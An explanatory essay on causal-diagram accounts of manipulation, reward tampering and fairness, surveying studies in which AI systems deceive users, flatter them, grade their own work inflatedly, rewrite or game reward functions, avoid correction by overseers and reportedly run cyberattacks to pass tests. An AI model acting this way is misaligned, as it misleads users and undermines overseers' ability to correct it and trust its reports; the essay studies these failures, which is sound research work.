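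This works only if the predictions describe the user as he was before the recommender influenced him. If the designers train the model on people who have already seen a run of polarising posts, it may learn that a second post earns 0.8 after a polarising first one. The predicted total is then 1.2 again, which restores the incentive to polarise the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if a user saw it on its own.

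A less obvious drawback of the frozen model is that it also discourages teaching. Suppose a dry introductory lecture on astronomy, which earns 0.4 today, replaces the polarising post. The user learns something, becomes curious, and clicks on tomorrow's lecture with probability 0.8. The frozen model gives the lecture 0.9, the same as the polarising post, so the recommender again chooses the safe option. A designer may accept this drawback because it is hard to trust a click-seeking system with anyone's education. But the two cases have the same arrows and the same numbers, so nothing in the causal model makes one manipulation and the other teaching.

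### Honest argument takes the same path

The difficulty is more general, because an honest argument also works by changing what someone believes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes two relevant experiments. In one, 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI system. Three exchanges reduced their belief by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still present two months later. In the other, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda. Both the conversations and the propaganda influenced people's stated views through their beliefs, so a rule against that path would forbid the debunking as well as the propaganda.

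A rule that forbade only influence through preferences, and not through beliefs, would prohibit some harmless influence and permit some manipulation. It would prohibit the astronomy lecture, because the lecture changes what the user wants. It would also permit a taxi driver to tell a traveller falsely that the last train has gone. The traveller takes the taxi because of the lie, but his preference for getting home hasn't changed.

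A more promising repair is to divide the path. In the college admissions example, preparation and coaching both influenced the decision through the test score, and the committee needed variables upstream of the score to tell them apart. A similar division may work for belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as a process that offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. It defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason. A diagram could then have an allowed path from a message to belief through reasoning, and a forbidden path that bypasses reasoning.

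But innocent influence also commonly uses the second path. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often accept testimony because they think the source is credible, without consciously reasoning about what it tells them, and that this is unlikely to be manipulation. Mental shortcuts raise the same problem. Someone who guesses that the larger of two cities is the one he has heard of deliberates little, but the shortcut is rational as long as famous cities tend to be larger.

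Manipulation also uses the first path. The traveller reasons well from what the taxi driver told him, and a patient can carefully weigh a forged clinical trial. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly cover such cases by counting misrepresentation as a way round informed reasoning, but then whether someone's reasoning is engaged can't be the variable that separates the paths. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) adopt a distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason, outside a person's awareness, and manipulation that counters it, by stirring up emotions that he is fully aware of and that go against his own judgement. They also concede that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to sustain in practice, because many conversations contain both.

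More mediators would therefore help, but probably not enough. Suppose the diagram has a variable for fear. A smoke alarm and a fraudulent email from "your bank" both work through fear, and the difference is whether there is a fire. That suggests looking at an arrow on the other side of the message, from the facts to what the speaker says. The alarm is silent when there is no smoke, whereas the fraudster sends the same email whatever the state of the account. On this view the trouble with much manipulation is a missing path, from the truth to the message, and no way of subdividing the path from message to belief will reveal it. (Nor is this a complete test. A salesman who mentions only the true facts that favour his product passes more of it than he should.)

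### Measuring how influence works

Even a good list of mediators is useful only if someone can measure them. Most experiments on persuasion by AI record people's views before and after a conversation, which measures the total effect but reveals little about which mediators produced it. The total effect can be large. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, conversations with AI moved people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. In another, with 76,977 participants, AI moved opinions on policy by 12 points. Bengio and colleagues find much less evidence about manipulation outside the laboratory, where distributing a message often costs more than writing it and rival messages compete with it. They also report that researchers understand little about how the influence works, or whether AI instills false beliefs as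 effectively as true ones.

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure the process and the result separately. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side, and the others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they left this out and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to support a cause.

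An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was explicitly told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, without being told to manipulate.

That instruction is close to an intervention on the forbidden mediator. If the cues accounted for most of the influence, using far more of them should have influenced far more people. On policy, both versions of the model strengthened and reversed more opinions than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version strengthened more existing views, but it didn't reverse more of them or persuade more people to stake money. On health, the manipulative version reversed more views than either alternative,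 while the version with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer than the cards did.

One explanation is that most of the influence on policy came from ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier large experiments in which persuasion depended mainly on how many facts the replies contained. Another is that the cues worked against each other. Participants moved less towards the model's side in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned some group or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting. Both versions also argued for one side and concealed that they were doing so, so the experiment doesn't compare manipulation with honest advice.

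The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. If the strength of each path depends on the population as well as the subject, a measurement from one setting may not apply in another.

Another approach is to interfere with the mediator on the listener's side. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of them, the interface labelled the agent's manipulative tactics and explained their purpose, starting after the third reply. Participants without the labels moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was pushing, compared with 3.3 points for those with labels.

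The 12-point difference does not isolate the effect of the covert path, because the labels revealed the agent's hidden aims as well as its tactics. Participants' trust in the agent's good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and people who distrust an adviser discount even good arguments. To isolate the covert path, the experiment would have needed an honest agent with similar warnings attached, to show how much the warnings alone reduce persuasion.

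The labels were accurate only because the interface had access to the agent's plan for each reply. Smith and colleagues found the tactics hard to identify without that plan. When two of them independently labelled 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. This difficulty is a serious obstacle to any rule that forbids influence through "manipulative tactics", because a path-specific effect is no better defined than the variable in the middle of the path.

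### Training on users' reactions

Based on the recommender example, we would expect a system trained on people's reactions to learn to influence them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by repeatedly training small language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. The models had already received ordinary safety training.

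One of their settings resembles the two-day recommender. A user is wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks a chatbot for advice. If he goes ahead, he enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the harmful action. It got higher ratings by changing what the user did, just as the recommender got more clicks by changing his opinions. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. They also failed to show that the process can happen slowly, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with training over one or two. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a user within a short conversation, but weak evidence that it will gradually change his tastes.

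In another setting the simulated users wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft. When only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions, encouraged only them and gave everyone else proper advice. This behaviour would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect it.

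Blocking one form of influence sometimes produced another. A booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, which were easy to recognise, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, which was harder to object to. For instance, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

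Some of the behavior the models learned doesn't follow the diagram's forbidden path. When asked about politics, the models learned to agree strongly with whatever the user already thought. This earns approval directly, without needing to change the user's opinions. A frozen model of the user would also reward it, because the user liked agreement from the start.

Flattery of this kind may not need an incentive. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at successive training stages in three open language models. Developers first train a model to predict general text, then to imitate example answers, and only then on judgements about which answers people prefer. Across nine comparisons, the flattery score after the second stage was at least 92% of the score after the third. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average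 of 4.2 percentage points.

This doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how errors in people's judgements can tilt the reward towards agreement, and in its experiments the tilt predicted which way a model's behaviour drifted. Both findings can be true if the tilt differs between datasets. But they limit what an incentive diagram can show. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative is to imitate manipulation in its training text. Removing every path from the model's replies through the user's opinions to its reward would not remove that source of manipulation.

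Two further studies bear on the frozen user model, although neither set out to test it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win over a simulated audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The audience had 20 fixed personas, so the models couldn't gain by changing anyone's character. Harmful behaviour still increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour. In one model, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, and disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. The exception was disinformation in the other model's social media posts, which fell. The rates stayed low, but the increases fit the fact that a fixed persona still believes what a sales pitch tells it. Freezing people's lasting preferences removes the incentive to change those preferences, but not the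 incentive to mislead people within a single message.

The closest commercial system to the frozen design comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples from the company's chatbot to predict whether a user would mark a reply with a heart. They rewarded a new version of the chatbot for high predictions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The predictor uses up to ten turns of earlier conversation, so it doesn't meet Everitt and colleagues' requirement that it describe a user whom the chatbot has never influenced. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly optimised chatbot received 28% more hearts than the baseline, which received one on about one reply in a thousand.

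The chatbot also became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it when the user had shown no sign of ending the conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The live trial confirmed that Han and colleagues' predictor was largely right about hearts. But hearts were an imperfect measure of a good conversation, so the chatbot could get more of them without improving its conversations or changing anybody's preferences.

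## Reward tampering as influence on the scoring process

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term reward tampering only for inappropriate influence on the process that computes the reward, as when the cleaning robot rewrites the program that counts its points. Meta's chatbot got more hearts by saying goodbye, but it had no way to change how the company counted them. The researchers would call this gaming, because the chatbot exploited a badly chosen reward that the software computed correctly. In the paper, which first appeared in 2019, they give a causal model of tampering and work out which designs remove the incentive for it.

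### Intended and implemented rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. Textbooks usually treat the reward as given, but in a real system something has to compute it, typically a program that takes sensor readings and returns a number. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two reward functions. The implemented function is the program that actually runs, and the intended function gives the rewards that would lead the agent to do what its designers want. If S_t is the state of the world at time t, then

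observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t) and intended reward = R(S_t; Θ\*),

where Θ_t stands for the settings of the implemented function at that time and Θ\* for the settings the designers intend. The agent maximises the observed reward.

The settings can change from one step to the next. The designers may correct a mistake in the program, and the agent may be able to change the program too. The agent's action can therefore influence later rewards by changing the state of the world, as when a robot earns points by cleaning, or by changing the settings. The path from the action through the settings to the reward is forbidden.

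Some influence on the settings is legitimate. A robot that asks its owner whether the balcony counts as a room may prompt a useful correction. Everitt and colleagues allow for this by listing conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to eventually match the intended one, such as the agent leaving the source code alone and not interfering with corrections. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. The modeller therefore has to specify what the designers were assuming and which part of the world counts as the reward function. Neither can be derived from the diagram, and the same is true of the lists of forbidden paths in fairness.

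Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, so the intended function gives +1 for each diamond in the area and −1 for each rock. By mistake, the implemented function starts with these signs reversed. A user stands on a square next to the agent's starting place and corrects both signs if the agent walks over that square. Each sign also has its own square, and the agent reverses the sign by standing there. The designers assume that the agent will neither walk round the user nor step on the squares that control the signs.

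The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all three fit in the goal area and only their final arrangement earns a reward.

| What the agent does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, reverses the diamond setting and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

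An ordinary agent that plans well will choose the last row, making both settings positive and then collecting everything. But the middle row is worse for the designers, even though the agent in it never changes the program. Avoiding the user is also tampering, because it prevents a correction the designers were relying on.

### Judging the future by the current function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation. When the agent plans at time k, it evaluates every future state with the reward function in place at time k. It adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, whereas an ordinary agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_t). Θ_k is already fixed, so nothing the agent does now can change it.

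In the grid, the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Under that function, delivering both rocks is worth 2. Reversing the diamond setting and delivering everything is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, because the agent still evaluates the diamond with the old setting. The agent therefore no longer has an incentive to reverse the setting.

The frozen user model repairs the recommender in the same way. Both designs let the action affect the world as usual but compute the reward as if the variable on the forbidden path had kept an earlier value.

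The agent will use a different reward function later if somebody changes the settings. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area in the morning and push them out again in the afternoon. How it responds to the possibility of such changes depends on whether it takes them into account when planning.

Suppose the agent expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function is in place by then. It then has an incentive to keep the present function, so that its later actions serve its present goal. The repair has therefore replaced an incentive to rewrite the function with an incentive to protect it from correction. In the grid, the agent stays off the settings squares, but it also walks around the user and delivers both rocks, the worst result in the table.

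If the agent plans as though it would always use its current reward function, it has no reason to protect that function. It walks past the user on its way to the rocks, the user corrects the settings, and from then on the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

This good result depends partly on the layout. The user's square is directly below the agent's starting place, beside a wall. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep delivering rocks, because the design gives it no incentive to seek correction or resist it.

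Indifference has other drawbacks. The agent won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it can't prepare for a correction that is obviously coming. It might wedge the diamond into a corner where nobody could get it out, because its current reward function assigns no value to having the diamond later. Everitt and colleagues suggest that agents that plan for several possible reward functions may be more careful about such damage. They leave designers to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than openness to correction. A designer could make this choice without noticing, just by picking a standard learning algorithm. Work that Everitt and colleagues cite suggests that some versions of SARSA may naturally produce agents that guard their reward function, while Q-learning may produce indifferent ones.

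The guarantee of indifference also depends on assumptions about the rest of the world. The reward function must affect events only through the agent's own actions. If other people or machines can read the function, an agent may gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not directly on the settings. For an agent that guards its reward function, the settings must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change them to learn from the user's reaction.

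### Tampering with the inputs

Even a perfect reward function gives the wrong reward if it receives false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function's inputs as a separate problem. They model it with a variable for how the facts that matter to the task relate to what the function observes.

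In the second grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it saw the last time it looked at the goal area. By visiting a special square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area.

Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't help here, because the current function would reward the pictures too. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's estimate of the state of the world. An agent that has taped a picture over its lens still has to keep track of what is behind the picture, if only to predict what it would see with the picture removed. Its estimate therefore contains no diamond, and the agent gets no reward. But the reward function must be able to read this estimate. If the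 estimate consists of thousands of numbers inside a neural network, the agent may find combinations that the function misreads.

The boundary between tampering and ordinary behaviour again depends on what the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues say that tampering begins when the relationship between the relevant facts and the input leaves its intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this is ordinary behaviour. If the robot holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera still works normally, but the image no longer has the intended relationship to the relevant facts.

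### When people supply the reward

Designers often can't write down a good reward function, so they train one on people's judgements. Those people are then part of the scoring process, and an agent can raise its reward by influencing them. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for interference with how the reward function is trained or updated, and count it as a form of tampering with the reward function.

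They also suggest that some social media algorithms may already tamper with their rewards. If an algorithm's intended task is to provide useful content, and it gets more likes by influencing its users' emotions, it has interfered with the process meant to measure usefulness. Influencing users this way manipulates them, and it is also reward tampering because it changes the score.

Manipulation can occur without tampering, as when a sales agent that earns a point for each sale lies to its customers but the company records every sale correctly. Tampering can also occur without manipulation. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked language models to act as customer service agents and send each customer a link for rating the conversation. Some of the simulated customers were friendly and others belligerent. A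 model can improve its average rating by not sending the link to the belligerent ones. This changes no customer's opinion, but the ratings no longer represent all the customers.

A model can influence its reward even when the judgements behind that reward are complete and honest. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, when a question contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention AI and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. After training on these preferences, the model mentioned AI in 100% of its answers, up from 19%. Human raters showed similar preferences in a survey.

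Given pairs of otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Training still rewarded mentions of AI along with quality, because the preference data recorded which answer was better but not why. The same method amplified promotion of brands such as Tesla, claims that one sex is superior, and talk of self-preservation.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into the model themselves, so their experiment shows that this route exists but not that models find it unaided. The route also makes it hard to specify which causal path to forbid. The influence runs from the model's answers through the preference data to the reward function, which is also how training on feedback is supposed to work, since people can only judge the answers a model gives them. A rule against the whole path would forbid the training along with the bias, much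 as a rule against influencing beliefs would forbid honest argument along with propaganda.

Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats feedback purely as evidance about what its designers intend. If feedback affects the agent's reward only through what it learns, the agent would have no incentive to corrupt the feedback, because corrupted feedback would be of no use to it. It would still have an incentive to get more feedback, and might interrogate its user to get it. It would also need an accurate theory of how people give feedback, because with the wrong theory it could dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

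### Bad rewards that nobody tampers with

If we remove the user and the two settings squares from the first grid, the agent can no longer tamper with anything. It delivers both rocks, gets an observed reward of 2, and leaves the designers with −2. All of its influence on the reward runs through the state of the world, which is the permitted path.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of older safety tests into text and finds the same failure in language models. In Boat Race, the agent gets points for moving onto arrows around a circuit, and its designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow and back off, and the program correctly counted the points each time it landed on the arrow. On the hidden measure of progress, it averaged 12.7, while another model that completed laps averaged 48.4.

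The prompts didn't mention laps, so the model may have failed because it hadn't been told the task. Çağatan and Zhao tested this with a different model, which had scored −9.1. Telling it to complete laps raised its score to 22.0. Not knowing the task therefore explained much of that model's failure, but even with the instruction it did much worse than the best model did without being told.

A forbidden-path account of tampering therefore covers only some of the ways an agent can get reward without doing its job. It can identify influence that corrupts a good reward function, but it can't be used to judge whether the function was good in the first place. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs leave open the problem of choosing the right reward. An agent with no incentive to tamper may even pursue a bad reward more reliably.

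Some cases are hard to classify. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded. The survey presents this as an early example of gaming a simple measure. The behavior also looks like input tampering, because the claw gave the scoring process a misleading view, and it is close to deception, because the scoring process was a person.

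### What happens when tampering is possible

Most recent experiments study reward hacking, which covers both gaming and tampering. Two of them isolate tampering well enough to test whether an incentive produces it.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward, while in another, the reward came from an external measure. On summarising news articles, the self-rewarding models reached a reward of about 0.95 while their accuracy was about 0.05. Their grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward.

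The comparison removes only the arrow from the grade to the reward. It suggests that the incentive produced about 0.37 of the inflation, and that the models would have overrated their summaries considerably without it. In film review classification, where right answers are clearer, the inflation with self-reward was only about 0.20. One of the models reached an accuracy of 0.75 on simple arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and tamper with its reward at the same time.

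A small incentive can also do a lot of damage. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents had three artificial needs, which grew over time and which they could relieve by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each step paid the fall in a quantity D, the sum of the squares of the needs. Over a whole episode these payments add up to

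(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

which can't exceed the starting value D₀. With three needs of 0.5 each, that is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Some agents also had a button that reset all their needs to zero. The button couldn't raise the limit of 0.75, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, finishing the task could earn more than that. The best plan was to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal. In a simplified version of the grid, pressing added at most 0.048 to what an agent could earn without it. Yet agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the button ended up acting almost at random. In one version of the task, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

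Causal influence diagrams are least useful in a case like this. They do not show the size of an incentive, and they describe only optimal policies. The optimal policies here press the button and still finish the task, but the harm came from agents that never learned an optimal policy.

### From small cheats to larger ones

In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, though they had no training in how to do this. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but neither training them not to exploit the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. Uuk and colleagues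 consider this weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers designed the environments to encourage such a progression.

A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training. Rogero reports that learning to exploit rewards greatly increased the model's other bad behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable worked better. The model could then cheat without disobeying anyone, and the cheating spread less to other behaviour. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work has found gaps in it. If the result holds, the consequences of taking a causal path can depend on whether the agent had permission,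 which the arrows from its action to its reward don't show.

### How often language models do it

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 realistic tasks, such as cleaning data and speeding up code, that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

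Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in four pairs of models, using eight settings that included the customer service test. Models exploited their tasks 32% to 170% more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning than before it. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

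All 13 models also took shortcuts more often when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 0% to 1.8%. That increase could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and checked intermediate steps, which reduced exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8% with no significant difference in task success. These measures block opportunities to tamper but leave the incentive in place. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this approach to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most defences. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation carried out real cyberattacks on outside organisations, apparently to do better on their tests.

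Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games, where software could detect whether a model used them. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it across the five models tested but didn't end it. In repeated games of Wordle, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

In their main comparison, of 12 models in 21 games, the rate of exploitation also varied widely with the type of opportunity. On average, models exploited a bug in the game's code in 35% of trials and read a hidden file with the solution in 13%. In two-player games, they read their opponent's instructions in 18% of trials but inserted text into what the opponent saw in only 4%. Some of this variation may only reflect how easy each opportunity was to find.

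Tampering in the strict sense was a minority of the exploits in Thaman's tests as well. Skipping required steps or faking their results accounted for 31%, and using leaked information for 24%. Tampering and three other categories together made up less than half. In one case of leakage, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file. It found a file intended for the grader that already listed the answers, and copied them. o3 did not alter the grader, which correctly marked the answers as right. Unlike in tampering, the objectionable influence ran from the scoring process to the agent's decision.

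## Paths into a decision and paths out of it

In discrimination, as in o3's copying, the forbidden causal path leads into a decision, while in manipulation and reward tampering it leads from a decision to the agent's goal. The two kinds of path need different definitions and, in most proposals so far, different fixes.

### When every optimal policy responds

The instrumental control incentive describes paths out of a decision. Everitt and colleagues define the response incentive in *Agent Incentives* to describe paths into a decision. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention do(X = x) would change the decision for at least one setting of the random terms. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

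A designer can check a diagram for response incentives in two steps:

1. For each thing the agent observes, ask whether it reveals anything more about the utility to someone who already knows the decision and the other observations. If it doesn't, delete its arrow into the decision.
2. Look for a directed path from X to the decision along the arrows that are left.

At least one model with these arrows has a response incentive on X if and only if such a path exists. The first step is included because an agent loses nothing by ignoring a useless observation, so at least one optimal policy ignores it.

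In the grade-prediction example, a university's system observes each applicant's gender and high school. Race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of the student's education, and education influences the university grade. Gender influences none of these, so the first step removes the arrow from gender to the prediction. It keeps the arrow from high school, and with it the path from race through high school to the prediction. An optimal system can therefore ignore gender but may have to respond to race, even though it doesn't observe race.

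Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. The theorem is close to a restatement, since counterfactual fairness already forbids the decision from changing with the attribute. But it lets a designer rule out an incentive for unfairness from the arrows in the causal diagram alone, before building anything. Kusner and colleagues had shown only that an attribute must be upstream of a decision for the decision to be unfair in this sense. Gender and race are both upstream of the predicted grade, so that result can't distinguish between them.

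To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose students from strong schools average 70 at university and students from weak schools average 60. There are two equally large racial groups, and 80% of the first and 40% of the second attend strong schools. A system that minimises squared error predicts 70 for students from strong schools and 60 for students from weak ones. If a student in the second group attends a weak school but would have attended a strong one as a member of the first group, their predicted score is ten points lower because of their race.

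Everitt and colleagues fix this by removing the system's access to the high school. The system then predicts 66 for everyone, so race no longer affects the prediction, but the mean squared error rises by 24.

Hiding the school from the system also makes race useful for predicting the grade. While the system could see the school, learning a student's race would have told it nothing more about the grade. Without the school, knowing race would let it predict 68 for the first group and 64 for the second. In decision theory, race now has value of information, meaning that the system could do better by knowing it. If another input, such as a postcode, correlates with race, an optimal system will use it. Hiring has the same problem. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites evidence that readers of anonymised résumés can still recover the applicant's ethnicity from subtle cultural markers.

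Carey and colleagues discuss combining the two ideas, so that a system has an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. They apply this test to an insurer that predicts accidents from marital status and address. Race influences address, so it has a response incentive, but knowing it would add nothing to what the insurer learns from the address. Age influences accidents, so it would be worth knowing, but it has no path into the prediction. Under the combined test, the insurer therefore has no incentive for unfairness towards either.

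By the same test, neither the original grade predictor nor the repaired one has an unfair incentive towards race. People who think choice of school is a legitimate basis for prediction may welcome this result, while those who think unequal schooling is the injustice will prefer the stricter test. This is the old disagreement about which variables are resolving, and the combined test treats whatever the system can observe as resolving.

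A response incentive isn't bad in itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses the button. It would be unwelcome for the system to influence the button in turn by keeping people from pressing it. The designer wants to remove the path from race into the decision, but to keep the path from the button and remove any incentive to use the path back to it.

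### Changing the inputs or the reward

The usual repairs depend on whether the path leads into or out of the decision. A university can choose what its predictor sees, so it can cut a path just before the decision. A social media company can't stop posts from influencing the people who read them, so the frozen user model cuts the next arrow, which runs from the readers' changed opinions to the reward.

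Hiding information about the user would not have removed the recommender's incentive, because the system in the two-day example favoured the polarising post without using any such information. Hiding information does limit targeting, since the chatbot that encouraged drug use only in users who rewarded it could not have singled them out without their descriptions. It might then have given everyone good advice or everyone bad advice, depending on which produced more reward on average.

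Designers can also repair discrimination by changing the reward. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) argue that designers often should. Their example is an employer who wants to hire people who will serve many customers well. The utility of hiring someone is the quality of their work, Q, multiplied by the hours they will work, W. Parental leave, S, reduces those hours. The employer can't observe future leave, but can partly predict it from an application that reveals gender and age.

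Neither counterfactual fairness nor the response incentive detects the problem. Future leave doesn't influence the application, so there is no directed path from leave to the hiring decision. Every policy based on the application therefore passes both tests, including a policy of guessing who will take leave and rejecting them.

Jørgensen and colleagues ask instead whether the protected attribute would still be worth knowing to an employer who already knew certain essential features, here the quality of the applicant's work. If so, they call the utility function unfair. Their suggested replacement, with D equal to 1 for hiring and 0 for rejecting, is

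U = D × Q × (W − E[W | S]),

which counts only the hours a person works above or below the average for people who take the same leave.

Suppose an employer has one job to fill and two applicants who do equally good work. One will take leave and work 1,100 hours, and the other will work 1,700. The original utility is higher for the second applicant, while the adjusted utility is the same for both. But if hours depend only on leave and chance, the bracket averages zero for everybody, so choosing a better worker doesn't raise the adjusted utility either. A more limited adjustment would add back the hours lost to leave, so that both applicants count as working 1,700 hours and only a difference in the quality of their work could favour one of them.

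This approach also requires a moral judgement, because someone has to choose the essential features. But it weakens the contrast between the two kinds of repair. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that any constraint on a policy implicitly changes the utility, as though forbidden policies had a utility of minus infinity. The frozen user model and the leave-adjusted hours have much the same effect, because each makes something the system could exploit, a changed opinion or a predictable absence, worthless to it.

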